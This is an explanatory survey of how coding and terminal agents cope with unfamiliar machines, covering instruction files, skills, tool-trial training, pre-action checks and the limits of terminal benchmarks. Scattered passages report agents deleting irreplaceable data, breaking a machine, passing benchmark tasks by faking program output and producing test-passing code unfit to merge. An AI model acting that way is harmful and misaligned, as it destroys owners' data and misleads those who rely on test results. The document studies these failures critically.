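| SWE-bench Lite | Generated by a model | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Lesser-known repositories | Generated by a model | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Lesser-known repositories | Provided by developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files had no effect. All three changes in success could easily be due to chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

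The agents mostly followed the instructions. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it kept looking for the instruction file and rereading it even though the text was already in its context.

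Unlike the many agents that ignored planted solutions, these agents paid attention to what they were given. The files probably rarely contained the fact that determined whether the agent succeeded, since an agent can learn a project's layout by listing its folders. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the agent needs and can't get from the README.

The experiment may understate how much a good file would help on the billing server. For the lesser-known repositories, a model had written a detailed specification of each task, while the user with the full disk typed one sentence. The benchmark also measured only whether the code passed its tests, so it would not count the benefit of a file that stopped an agent from deleting the invoices.

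A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no improvement in correctness in tests of two agents on three Python repositories, though it could not rule out gains smaller than 10–15 points. Giving the agents only selected parts of the context did reduce wasteful runs of the full test suite.

### Skills

Skills, the folders of instructions that an agent opens when it needs them, have done better in tests. *SkillsBench* tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had prepared. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), where models probably knew more already.

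Some of that gain may come from how the benchmark grades answers. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited the benchmark's code and reanalysed 7,554 public runs. They found two tasks where the benefit depended on the grader and one that did not fully define its terms. Skills raised the pass rate by an average of 74.6 points on these three tasks, compared with 18.7 points across all 87. If all tasks count equally, removing the three lowers the overall gain by only about two points.

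Scores fell on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. In the runs that *SkillsBench* examined, some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced an approach that already worked better. Others directed the agent to a program it couldn't debug. Skills could plausibly do harm in these ways, but Zhang and Long found that none of the drops was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tasks tested.

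Shorter skills also seem to work better than exhaustive ones. Scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with compact skills and 21.5 points on tasks with standard-length skills, but by only 0.7 points on tasks with comprehensive documentation. The tasks differed between these groups, so length may not be the cause.

When agents had to write their own skills first, their pass rates fell 8.1–11.5 points below the level without skills in the three combinations tested. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, and sometimes the skill was wrong but written with confidence. A later experiment, *Skill∞* (2026), found a smaller drop, from 45.5% to 42.9%. Its own method, which starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically, reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills prepared by people. The developers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that a model can write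 useful skills if it has a way to improve them.

*SkillsBench* rejected skills that contained the solution to a particular task, so its results mainly concern background knowledge. For example, a skill for clearing disks could include a rule to look for another copy before deleting a backup, but the fact that `old_backup` is the only copy belongs in an instruction file. The evidence for written context is therefore strongest for general procedures and much weaker for facts about one project.

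### Training a model to try tools first

No skill or instruction file may exist for an in-house program such as `billctl`. ToolMaster, a method from Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, trains a model to experiment with unfamiliar tools before relying on them. The training has four steps:

1. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, receives a question and a set of tools. Its instructions are to try the tools on sample inputs, then answer the question and correct any errors along the way.
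2. The researchers keep only the records that reach a correct answer and include a plan, deliberate trials and self-correction.
3. The smaller model learns to reproduce these records through supervised fine-tuning, using 1,500 questions.
4. The smaller model then practises on another 800 questions by reinforcement learning. It makes four attempts at each and earns one point for following the required format and one for a correct answer, as judged by another model.

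One test question was how many more letters Lori Lyons's first name has than the first name of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. The model trained with ToolMaster first tried the name-extracting tool on both names, then found the sibling, Tom Hood, and answered correctly. A model trained by a different method called the family-relationship tool right away, using an option that didn't exist, `output_format`. It removed the option after getting an error, but later used it again with a similar tool and never found the answer.

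With Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model, ToolMaster raised the score on ToolHop, a benchmark outside its training data, from 16.68% to 37.38%. The best competing method reached 33.96%. On the benchmark closest to the training data, ToolMaster scored 66.37%, which fell to 61.50% when the training records showed correct solutions without trials and corrections.

Gao and colleagues also divided ToolHop's tools into three groups by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools. ToolMaster called the right tools more successfully than the version trained without trials in all three groups, with the clearest gains for the least and most similar tools. The version without trials favoured familiar tools, while ToolMaster used the three groups about equally. ToolMaster's advantage in correct answers was larger on questions that needed at least one of the least similar tools. These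 results are consistent with trials helping with unfamiliar tools, although tools with similar documentation can behave differently.

### Grouping tools by what they do

An agent can also waste its time on trials. Fang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning left agents trying unrelated tools even when an unfamiliar one did the same job as a tool they knew. Inside the model, tools from the same application had similar representations, whatever they did. Their method, ToolCompass, changes this during training:

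1. The researchers assign each training tool to a class by function. For example, `amazon.search_products` and `spotify.search_songs` both belong to "search".
2. Each time the agent calls a tool, the training program takes the numbers that represent the call inside the model and converts them into a vector of length 1.
3. For each class, the program keeps a prototype, a running average of the directions of its calls.
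4. Training pulls each call towards the prototype of its own class and pushes different classes apart. The agent also learns from its success on the tasks, as usual.
5. When training ends, the researchers discard the prototypes, and the agent runs at no extra cost.

The pull in step 4 comes from an estimate of which class a call belongs to. If z is the call's vector and μₖ is the prototype of class k, the estimated probability of that class is

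p(k | z) = exp(μₖ · z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ · z / τ)

The product μₖ · z measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, and τ controls how much of the probability goes to the closest class. Suppose there are only two classes, "search" and "delete", and a search call has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to them. With τ = 0.4, the value that worked best, the probability of "search" is e² / (e² + e⁰·⁵), or about 82%. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability.

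The table shows success rates in AppWorld on tasks that needed applications absent from training.

| Training method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.83 | 61.15 |
| ToolMaster | 57.55 | 61.87 |
| ToolCompass | 64.75 | 70.02 |

ToolMaster barely improved on ordinary reinforcement learning in this comparison, which casts some doubt on how widely its benefits apply. However, a rival team ran the comparison and had to adapt ToolMaster for it.

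With ToolCompass, agents made more useful trials than with ordinary reinforcement learning (12.61 on average, compared with 10.47) and far fewer unproductive ones (4.07, compared with 12.75). Training the agent to match a reference sequence of calls cut useful trials to 4.21, and the agent did worse on the unfamiliar applications than with ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent should therefore make fewer unproductive trials without giving up useful ones.

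An agent trained this way might recognise that `billctl purge` is a kind of deletion, but it would still have to read the documentation to learn which records the command removes.

### Checking facts before each change

An agent can also gather facts when it is about to act. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already contains three other items, so an agent that orders the whole cart buys things the user didn't ask for.

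They examined 30 failed AppWorld runs by GPT-5-mini. In 11, the agent had never obtained the information it needed, and in ten it had the information but overlooked it. Their method, ACCORD, addresses both problems in four steps:

1. Before any tasks begin, a program or a model sorts the available actions into those that only read and those that change something.
2. When the main agent proposes a change, the scaffold pauses it and sends the proposal, the task and the history to a second agent.
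3. The second agent picks out relevant facts from the history and uses read-only actions to find any that are missing.
4. If the facts support the change, it goes ahead. If they don't, the scaffold adds the conflicting evidence to the main agent's history, and the main agent proposes something else.

The main agent's prompt also tells it to explore first and to inspect contents instead of guessing. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed with a standard agent and with ACCORD.

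| Model | Normal tasks, standard | Normal tasks, ACCORD | Harder tasks, standard | Harder tasks, ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 | 81.5 | 63.1 | 69.8 |

Much of GPT-5-mini's gain came from the prompt. On the harder tasks, the two added instructions alone raised its score from 42.0% to 60.4%, and the second agent added only 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, it added 6.0 points. The instruction to explore first slightly lowered the score when used alone, from 63.7% to 61.9%, while the instruction to inspect contents raised it to 69.6%. The agent may lose track of facts from an early survey before it needs them.

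Asking GPT-5-mini to critique and refine its own proposed changes did not help either. Its score fell by 3.6 points on normal tasks and 1.9 on harder ones, apparently because it rejected good actions based on wrong assumptions. A review needs fresh evidence from the environment, which ACCORD gets, but it has to make extra model calls before each change.

ACCORD would be harder to use in a shell. AppWorld labels the actions that change data, but the same shell command can either read data or change it. For example, `find` lists files, while `find -delete` removes them. The command that emptied the personal website's database was called `diff`, which sounds harmless. If a model had classified it as read-only, ACCORD would have allowed it, and the second agent might have run it as a check.

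### Asking the user

On the billing server, ACCORD's second agent could find the invoices in `old_backup` and search for another copy, but only a person could explain why no other copy exists.

Jiang and colleagues designed ACCORD to look for answers in the environment, so their results don't show how often agents ask for help or whether the replies are useful. Engländer and colleagues told their agents not to ask for help. An agent given such an instruction can look cautious or reckless on a benchmark, but its behavior there doesn't show whether it would ask a real owner.

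Agents are likely to ask too few questions, because an agent that doesn't doubt a false premise sees no reason to ask about it. Many of the wrong assumptions described above went undoubted in this way. A fixed rule could help, such as having the agent ask before it deletes anything that it can't restore and whose importance it can't establish.

The wording of a question also matters. If the agent asks "May I run `rm -r old_backup`?", a user who knows only that the disk is full may well say yes. It would be better to ask, "This folder contains last year's invoices, and I can't find another copy. Who can confirm that we don't need it?" The second question gives the user the evidence and is easier to pass on to someone in finance.

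### Changing the environment

Song, Jayarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, changed the tools the agents used but not the models. They analysed 142 failed runs involving airline bookings, shop returns, customer records, medical records and an emulated Linux file system. In 27–30% of failures, depending on the model, the agent had not gathered the information it needed. In many of the others, it misused information it already had or reached its limit on steps or text.

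The researchers then made several changes:

- After `cd`, the environment reported the new folder and listed its contents. Agents had often mistaken which folder they were in.
- When a medical tool returned only part of a patient's record, it also gave the total number of entries.
- The airline tools refused changes that broke the company's rules, and marked which bookings the agent could change.
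- Some tools also returned a likely next result, such as the average of the times they had just listed, so that the agent didn't have to request it.

Average success rates rose by 6.7–12.5%, depending on the kind of work. The gain was 11.8% on the tasks the researchers used to design the changes and 7.0% on others, so some of the changes may have been fitted to particular tasks. The average cost of running the models fell by 7.1–17.7%, except in medical work, where it rose by 29–33% because agents now retrieved complete records. On the medical tasks used to design the changes, GPT-4.1's ten failures to find information disappeared, but four runs then reached their text limit.

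The GPT-5 agent that built a website in the wrong folder might have noticed its mistake if `cd` had listed the folder's contents, but only if the listing included hidden files, because the clue was the missing `.git` folder. An error message reading "`sudo` is not installed; you are already root" would have corrected Gemini at its first command.

Song and colleagues did not test production labels, dry runs, snapshots or narrow permissions. The arguments for these measures are based on how they work and on the incidents they might have prevented. Some help the agent avoid mistakes, while others limit the damage from them.

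| Measure | Main purpose | On the billing server | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer errors | Prevent mistakes | `billctl` rejects an unknown option and lists the real ones | A harmful command may produce no error |
| Production labels | Prevent mistakes | The server's name includes `prod` | A copied machine may keep the old label |
| Dry runs | Prevent mistakes | `billctl` lists the records it would remove | The list doesn't show which records matter |
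| Narrow permissions | Limit the cost | The agent can delete files in only one folder | The task may need wider access |
| Snapshots | Limit the cost | The owner can restore `old_backup` | The deleted files still take up space |

A label works only if the agent sees it. An agent that runs each command in a fresh process may never see a warning that the server prints at login, so putting the warning in the name of the machine or database is safer.

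Narrow permissions work even when the agent is certain and wrong, but they take planning. On Linux, the right to delete a file normally depends on the permissions of its folder, so an agent that can delete ordinary logs can usually also delete the auditors' access logs in the same folder. To prevent this, the administrator would first have to move the access logs to a separate folder with tighter permissions, and run the agent from an account other than root, because root can bypass these permissions.

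A snapshot records the state of a disk so that it can be restored later. Snapshots protect well in most tasks, but they work poorly when the task is to free space on a full disk. On file systems such as ZFS, deleting `old_backup` frees no space as long as a snapshot still holds its data. Backing up `old_backup` to another machine instead of taking a snapshot avoids this problem.

### Stale notes, risky trials and people's time

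Written context goes out of date without any warning to the agent. An instruction file from last winter might correctly name the backup machine and say that `old_backup` is safe to delete, but if either fact has changed by summer, the agent would be worse off for reading it. A date beside each claim would help, as would a command for checking it. Long files also distract agents. Lv and colleagues found that their agents did worse when irrelevant text surrounded a request.

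Trying commands gives an agent fresh information but can change the machine. Gao and colleagues warn that an agent trained to explore may damage data if its tools have side effects, and they recommend strict safeguards or an isolated environment. Running `billctl purge` on a copy of the database would safely show what the command does, but not whether anyone still needs the records.

Asking questions is safer but takes up people's time. If each answer takes seven minutes, an agent that asks about 20 folders separately uses 140 minutes of someone's time. One message listing all 20, with the agent's evidence for each, would take far less time to answer. The owner could then put the answers in the instruction file so that the next agent would know about the invoices without asking. Someone would have to update the file once the company replaced its backup machine.

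## What terminal benchmarks can and cannot show

Developers usually judge a new model or remedy by its benchmark score. A high score means an agent can finish tasks like those in the benchmark. How well the score predicts the agent's performance on the billing server depends on which tasks the designers chose, what the tests check and how many times the agent tried each task.

### How a Terminal-Bench task works

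Terminal-Bench scores the result of the agent's work, whatever commands it used. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), by a contributor who also reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, describes an early example. The agent had to install Windows XP on a virtual machine inside a Linux container and leave it at the login screen. The tests searched the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 Windows files and compared a screenshot with reference pictures, requiring a match of at least 85%. The task was left out of the official release because it took too long to run.

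The reviewer also considers a task unfair if its reference solution relies on facts the agent has no way to discover. The solution should therefore include commands that reveal a fault before it applies the fix. The paper recommends giving agents unrestricted access, because navigating permissions wastes their time, and says difficulty should come from the problem, not the environment.

These are good rules for a fair test, but they exclude tasks that depend on an undocumented fact, such as why `old_backup` matters. An agent with unrestricted access also gets little practice at working out what it isn't allowed to do.

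Final-state tests have gaps as well. In version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team began running the tests in a separate container that receives only certain files from the agent's container. This stops the agent from tampering with the tests, but tests that check only those files can't detect whether the agent deleted others. Some tasks also have loopholes. An audit of five public terminal benchmarks, cited by the reviewer, found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks with tricks such as faking a program's output.

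### Versions and scores

The same name has covered quite different sets of tasks.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | – |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Under 65% in the paper that introduced it |
| 2.1 | 2026 | – | Up to 84% by August 2026 |
| 3.0 | 2026 | 74 | 34.4% at launch, 43.5% by late August |
| 4.0 | 2026 | 66 | – |

The first release of Terminal-Bench covered anything from configuring networks to playing games, according to its website. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which was harder. The developers dropped easy tasks and ones they couldn't reproduce. Snorkel AI, a data company that has contributed tasks, explains that one dropped task, which involved downloading a YouTube video, stopped working reliably when YouTube changed its protection against bots. Removing it was sensible, but an agent at work has to deal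 with websites that change.

Scores dropped sharply with version 3.0, which has longer tasks from more fields. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The model was the same, so the drop does not reflect a change in its ability. The harder tasks separated the models better, with Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 growing from 4.9 points to 12.7. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score at launch, 34.4%. By 24 August, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 43.5%, according to Snorkel AI's *Why Frontier Agents Fail Real Engineering Work* (2026).

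For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours for every task so that the strongest models rarely run out of time. Two of the removed tasks had solutions on the public internet. Another two were "saturated", meaning every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts.

Removing saturated tasks, which every agent solves, lowers every agent's score. An agent that always solved the same 30 of 74 tasks would score 40.5%. Without two of the saturated tasks, it would score 28 out of 72, or 38.9%, with no change in ability. The team therefore now changes the main version number whenever an update requires agents to redo the tasks. After a smaller change to the tests, the team only has to regrade the old runs.

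### From recordings to tasks

To build *TerminalWorld*, its developers collected 80,870 recordings from asciinema, a website where people share their terminal sessions, and turned them into tasks in four steps:

1. They filtered out unsuitable recordings, which left 9,492.
2. A language model wrote an instruction that described the result the person wanted, and extracted a clean script from the recording as the reference solution.
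3. An agent built a container for each task and repaired it until the script ran without an error. This worked for 5,035 tasks.
4. An agent wrote tests and tried them out. The full script had to pass, an untouched container had to fail, and an incomplete script had to fail at least one test. This left 1,530 tasks.

Three of the developers compared 150 of the tasks with the original recordings and judged, by majority vote, that 136 (90.7%) kept the person's purpose. The developers also chose 200 tasks, favouring longer ones, checked them more closely by hand, and tested agents on them.

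The filters excluded recordings with destructive commands, such as `rm -rf *`, and sessions that consisted mostly of exploration with `ls` and `cat`. There were good reasons for both exclusions, including safety and the lack of a clear goal to test, but they removed some of the material most relevant to unfamiliar machines. As a result, the benchmark can't show how people explore a strange server or avoid destroying something on it.

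The containers are also incomplete copies of the original machines. A recording shows the commands and their output but not the rest of the disk, so the agent that built each container worked out what the script needed and installed that. If someone had recorded a clean-up of the billing server, the container might include the log files that the script deleted and leave out `old_backup`, because no command touched it.

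The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 62.5% of the 200 tasks, and the others passed 49.0–57.5%. Newer models have since come out and may score higher. Agents did worst on tasks with long solutions. They passed at most 41.2% of attempts in any group of tasks whose reference solutions had more than 20 commands, even where a person had finished in under a minute.

Some failures were caused by the testing setup rather than the agents. The testing software failed before Claude Opus 4.7 could start seven of the tasks, and without those its score would be 64.8%. The problem was worse for scaffolds that had to be installed inside the container. About a tenth of TerminalWorld's tasks use old versions of Linux whose package servers have shut down, so the installation often failed. OpenHands never started on 43 of the 200 tasks, and excluding those raises its score from 45.0% to 57.3%.

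The median overlap between agents' commands and the reference solutions was 21.4%. This isn't a comparison of agents with people at ordinary work, because the reference solutions came from recordings that were mostly rehearsed demonstrations, and a model had removed the typing errors and failed attempts.

### A correlation based on eight models

*TerminalWorld* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 only weakly predict scores on its own tasks, with a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The calculation uses eight models, whose developers ran the Terminal-Bench tests themselves.

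| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Scaffold there | TerminalWorld, all in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4 | Terminus-2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7 | Terminus-2 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.5 | Terminus-2 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | Terminus-2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 65.4 | Terminus-2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | Codex | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9 | DeepSeek's own | 50.0 |
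| MiniMax M2.7 | 57.0 | Claude Code | 49.0 |

Eight pairs of scores leave a great deal of uncertainty. The usual way to estimate it converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs. For r = 0.20, z is 0.203, and for n = 8 the standard error is 0.447. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z from −0.674 to 1.079. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with a strong positive relation, with none at all, or with a fairly strong negative one.

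The result also depends heavily on GPT-5.5. Without it, the correlation across the other seven models is about 0.57, again with a wide interval (−0.32 to 0.93). GPT-5.5 ran in the Codex scaffold at "xhigh" reasoning on Terminal-Bench, but in the Terminus-2 scaffold at "medium" on TerminalWorld. The scaffold alone probably doesn't explain its low TerminalWorld score, because it did no better there in Codex (48.5%), but the lower reasoning setting might.

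*TerminalWorld* concludes that its tasks test a distinct ability. That could well be true, since the tasks are different, but this correlation is poor evidence for it. A better test would run 30 or more models on both benchmarks with the same scaffold and settings.

### New to the benchmark, familiar to the model

The reference solutions in *TerminalWorld* use 1,280 different commands, and 91% of these don't appear in Terminal-Bench. This figure compares one benchmark with another, so it doesn't show that the tasks are unfamiliar to a model. A command missing from Terminal-Bench can still appear in thousands of pages of a model's training data. The examples in *TerminalWorld* include `terraform` and `ansible`, which are widely used programs for setting up servers, with public manuals and years of questions on forums.

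Size also explains part of the difference. *TerminalWorld* compared its 1,530 tasks with 241 from Terminal-Bench, and a collection six times as large will usually contain more commands.

The recordings are also public, so a model may have been trained on the transcript of the session a task is based on, including the commands that solve it. This doesn't prove that any model memorized a transcript, but nobody can assume the tasks were new to it. Terminal-Bench has a similar problem. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes the benchmark's main protection as a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that marks the data and works only if developers use it to keep the data out of training.

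Private software is a better source of unfamiliar material. In September 2026, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* tested agents on code licensed from companies and not available on the public internet. The best result, from Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, was 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and they involve problems such as billing and taxes, which would be difficult in any codebase. The score therefore doesn't show how many failures came from unfamiliar code rather than hard problems.

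### What the records of runs can add

Bin and colleagues calculated several measures from the trajectories of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The model made one attempt at each task in four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passed (%) | Malformed commands (%) | Failed set-up commands (%) | Runs with a late check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 241 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
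| SetupBench | 93 | 59.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 36.6 |
| LongCLI-Bench | 21 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 23.8 |
| BashArena | 640 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 66.2 |

A "malformed command" is a failed command whose error output matched certain patterns, such as a syntax error, a missing program, a wrong path or a refused permission. The rate is the share of all commands, including successful ones, that were malformed, so it would be small even if such errors made up a fair share of failures. But a rate that rounds to 0.0% is below 0.05%. If a tenth of all commands failed, fewer than one failure in 200 would have matched a pattern.

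That is surprisingly rare for wrong paths, which agents run into very often. Bin and colleagues describe one LongCLI-Bench run in which the agent encountered missing test paths and shell failures. One possible explanation is that the rule looked for error messages only in `stderr`, the channel that programs use for errors. If the scaffold merged this channel with ordinary output, the rule would have found almost nothing. It is safest to conclude only that the rule rarely matched, since the agent may have typed bad commands more often than the rule detected.

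The set-up commands, which manage things like packages and services, failed much more often. Some of those failures would be harmless, such as when a check returns a nonzero code because a package isn't installed yet.

A "late check" is any command that looked like a test or inspection and came within the last five actions or the last 20% of the run, whichever was longer. Bin and colleagues found one in only 23.8–36.6% of runs on the first three benchmarks. The measure leaves out earlier checks and counts useless late checks the same as good ones. Runs can also pass without a late check. On Terminal-Bench, 52.6% of runs passed and 29.5% had a late check, so at least 23.1% passed without one.

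Still, a late check would have helped in some cases. One Terminal-Bench task required the agent to install the Python module `pymagsac`. The agent repeatedly built and installed software, then ended the run without a final check that Python could load the module. The tests reported that the module did not exist. Running `python -c "import pymagsac"` at the end would have given the agent the same message while it could still act on it.

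Trajectories can also separate harmless failures from destructive ones. In a BashArena run, the agent tried to repair some system libraries and damaged the machine so badly that the shell could no longer load a library it needed. The agent then couldn't use the shell to repair the damage, and the official tests couldn't run. The run scored zero, the same as a run in which an agent changes nothing and gives up, though only the first would leave the owner of a billing server with a broken machine.

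The survey labels its 241 Terminal-Bench tasks version 2.1, but *TerminalWorld* gives 241 as the total for versions 1.0 and 2.0 combined, so the label may be wrong. The 29.5% shouldn't be compared with scores for a single version.

### Solving a task every time

Suppose an agent has a 62.5% chance of solving a task, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is

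1 − (1 − 0.625)⁵ = 99.3%

while the chance that it succeeds all five times is

0.625⁵ = 9.5%

The 99.3% figure is relevant if someone can check five answers and keep the best. On a live server, the agent's first attempt may change or delete data, so the owner needs it to succeed every time.

It would be wrong to conclude that Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 62.5% on TerminalWorld, would solve only 9.5% of the tasks five times in a row. The score is an average over tasks, and some are easier for it than others. Here are three imaginary benchmarks on which an agent averages 62.5%:

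| Chance of solving each task | Average (%) | At least once in five (%) | Five out of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% for every task | 62.5 | 99.3 | 9.5 |
| 100% for half the tasks, 50% for a quarter, 0% for a quarter | 62.5 | 74.2 | 50.8 |
| 100% for 62.5% of the tasks, 0% for the rest | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

If pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i, the expected share of tasks it solves in all k attempts is the average of pᵢᵏ over the tasks. This is at least the kth power of the average pᵢ, and usually higher. If the average pᵢ is 62.5%, the five-out-of-five rate can be anything from 9.5% to 62.5%. The single-attempt average can't narrow this range, so researchers have to repeat each task.

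If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all succeeded is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this is 56/252, or 22.2%. The benchmark's five-out-of-five rate is the average of this chance over all tasks.

ShellBench, a benchmark released on 24 November 2026, reports this kind of consistency. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes everyday tasks based on patterns in real, anonymised conversations with AI systems. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents using the leading models fail to complete, on average, four in ten of the 100 tasks. The agents get short requests and a messy workspace of emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets.

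Each agent attempted every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would succeed all three times on 21.6% of them on average. "Fewer than half" is too vague to show how much Astra's chance of success varied between tasks.

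ShellBench also found that about 10% of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement. In a task that involved preparing notes for handing over a laptop, 18.6% of attempts failed to recognise and hide a confidential bank token. In another task, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect bill payment. These tasks involve personal paperwork rather than servers, but they test whether an agent notices facts that the request doesn't mention.

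Repeating a task under identical conditions measures how much an agent's behavior varies on one machine, but not how well it would do on different machines. An agent that always deletes folders named `old_backup` would succeed every time on a machine where those folders are redundant, but it would lose data on a server where the folder held the only copy.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing how well a model handles an unfamiliar environment. It is a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

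The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people can solve all of the environments, although that doesn't mean every person solves every game. The best AI model scored 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The March score would have looked like strong support for the argument that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment, but by September that argument would have looked very weak.

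The foundation also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra from the same day in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the 62.7% came from the foundation's standard scaffold, which it uses to compare models from different companies, while the 99.9% came from a scaffold that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. How well an agent copes with a new environment therefore depends partly on how its scaffold stores and presents what the agent has already seen.

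The choice of scaffold also affects how well a model does terminal work. Bin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 80 code repairs, and it solved 58.75% of them in mini-SWE-agent and 76.25% in SWE-agent. Switching to the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro never changed a result by more than 2.5 points. On ShellBench, the choice of model generally mattered more than the scaffold, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the Pi scaffold and 38.1% in Claude Code. A company that picks a model from a leaderboard and runs it in a different scaffold may get quite different results.

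The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that models can explore. But in ARC-AGI-3, as in Dubey and colleagues' video game, mistakes do players little harm, and they can discover everything they need by playing. On the billing server, a mistake can do serious harm, and an agent can't learn everything it needs by exploring.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Work can also pass its tests and still be unfit to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to be merged into the project without changes. Common problems included missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality.

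That model is long out of date, and 18 tasks is a small sample. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked project maintainers to review a larger number of repairs by newer models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so some of the rejected repairs might have needed only a small correction.

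OpenAI's internal figures are more recent, but they measure how often agents complete research tasks without human help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of tasks of that length by October 2026, up from 23% in March. OpenAI was assessing its own agents, and it found that work that looked finished could need substantial correction. The figures show rapid progress, but not how often work that passes its tests is unfit to use.

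Better tests can close part of the gap. In one Terminal-Bench 3.0 task, the agent gets three symptoms of a fault in a program that groups users' activity into sessions, and a document describing how the program should behave. Snorkel AI, which built the task, found that agents often fixed whichever symptom was easiest to reproduce and then stopped. The tests replay whole sequences of events, so they catch partial repairs that would have passed a test of only the first symptom.

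Tests like these still depend on somebody knowing what the program should do, and the task includes a document describing this. But on the billing server, the rule about keeping the access logs for the auditors might exist only in an employee's memory, and nobody else could write a test for it without asking her.

### How to test familiarity by itself

Most comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar environments also change the difficulty. A fairer evaluation would give an agent the same task twice and change only how familiar it looks, much as Dubey and colleagues redrew a video game while keeping its layout.

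For example, on many Linux machines the command `journalctl --vacuum-size=500M` deletes old system logs until the archived ones take up less than 500 MB. The researchers could put the same program in a second container under the name `logkeep`, with the option `--shrink-to` in place of `--vacuum-size`. The files, the required result, the number of commands and the time limit would stay the same. A script would generate new names for each run, so they could not be in any model's training data. The names should be about as descriptive as the originals, because a meaningless name such as `x7q` would make the task harder for every model.

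Each version would have the same help text with only the names changed. In half of the runs, the researchers would include this text in the instruction. In the other half, the agent would have to find it. Invented pass rates show how to read the results:

| | Familiar names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Help text in the instruction | 80% | 78% |
| Agent has to find the help text | 75% | 50% |

The new names lower the agent's pass rate by 25 points when it has to find the help text, but by only two when the text is in the instruction. The two-point drop suggests that the new version is slightly harder in itself, or that old habits interfere. The other 23 points come from the agent failing to find or use information that was available to it. If both rows showed a drop of 25 points, better documentation would be unlikely to help.

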